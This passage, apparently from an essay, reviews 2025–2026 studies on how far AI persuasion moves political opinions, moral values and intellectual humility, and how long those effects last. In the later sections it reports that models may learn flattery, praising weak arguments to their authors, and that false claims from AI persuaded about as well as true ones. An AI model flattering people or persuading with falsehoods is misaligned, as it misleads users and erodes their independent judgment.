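AI can change opinions quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the first two experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI.

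The effects shrink over time, though some studies stopped too early to see it.

| Conversation | Time to follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Politics, with various AI models | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Politics, with human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, too little to detect |
| Moral judgments, with a chatbot | 2 weeks | All |
| Reflection to encourage intellectual humility, with AI | 2 weeks | All |

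The one-month figure comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). If the effect had kept fading at that rate, about one ten-thousandth of it would have been left after ten months (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). Hackenburg and colleagues found that far more remained. This suggests that most of the change disappears early and a small part lasts, though the two studies used different models and questions.

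Even that small part is large by historical standards. Ten months after a typical conversation, opinion was 1.9 points from where it would have been without it, a change that takes about six years at three points per decade. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points. But the debaters had picked policies they expected to argue for persuasively, and the AI argued only one side. During a real delay, both sides would have AI, and much of its influence would cancel out.

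People can also change their opinion on a policy without changing their values. In the fourth experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) directly tested whether chatbots can change people's moral judgments. The effect was no smaller after two weeks, but that comparison involved only about 50 people and was barely statistically significant. The researchers also counted any shift in the direction the chatbot was pushing as an effect, so they measured its influence and not whether anyone's judgment had improved.

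*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) is more relevant to reflection. Among 400 people, those who had the dialogue gained about 0.41 standard deviations in intellectual humility compared with the control group. People who take their own fallibility seriously might use a delay better than people who have only adopted a new opinion. Two weeks is too short to tell whether the gain would last for years.

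The evidence on disputes about facts is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's advantage mainly to the amount of information it supplied, about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and persuaded no better than debaters who had trained against it. The extra information could leave people better informed, but false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and people were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The experiments measured support for policies, so they don't show that opponents came to accept the same facts, which would settle a moral dispute that depends on those facts.

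### Flattery, uniform opinion and the power of developers

Moorhouse said in the discussion thread that a skill is much easier to train when it has plenty of uncontroversial right answers. Moral reasoning has few, so a model might learn something that resembles it but is closer to telling people what they want to hear. Newer models have been found to judge arguments better, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a model can grade a weak argument accurately in a test and still praise it to the person who wrote it. Dai also worries that AI will give different people very different answers, and wonders what Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, tells Musk about philosophy.

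Flattery would leave people more confident in the views they already hold, and so further from agreement. A model that gave everyone the same answer would bring them closer to agreement. Suppose each moderator in a deliberative poll unintentionally shifts their group's views by a random amount, typically 5 points. With forty groups and forty independent moderators, these shifts mostly cancel, leaving an average shift of only about 0.8 points (5/√40). If one AI model moderates all forty groups and shifts them the same way, the average stays at 5 points, and the result looks like a considered public judgment. Using several models would help less if they had learned from much the same text. For the same reason, agreement between models, which Bentham's Bulldog would treat as a sign of truth, might only show that they share a mistake.

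Whoever trains the models would have great influence over the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best AI, its developers could favour one side by deciding which positions it will argue for. More hopefully, they also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. This could matter most for causes with no organised movement yet, provided developers let their models argue for them.

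A government could check for this kind of influence before relying on AI in a national debate. It would randomly assign similar groups to models from different developers, give every group the same question and briefing, and compare their conclusions. If the conclusions differed consistently by developer, they would partly reflect the developers' choices.
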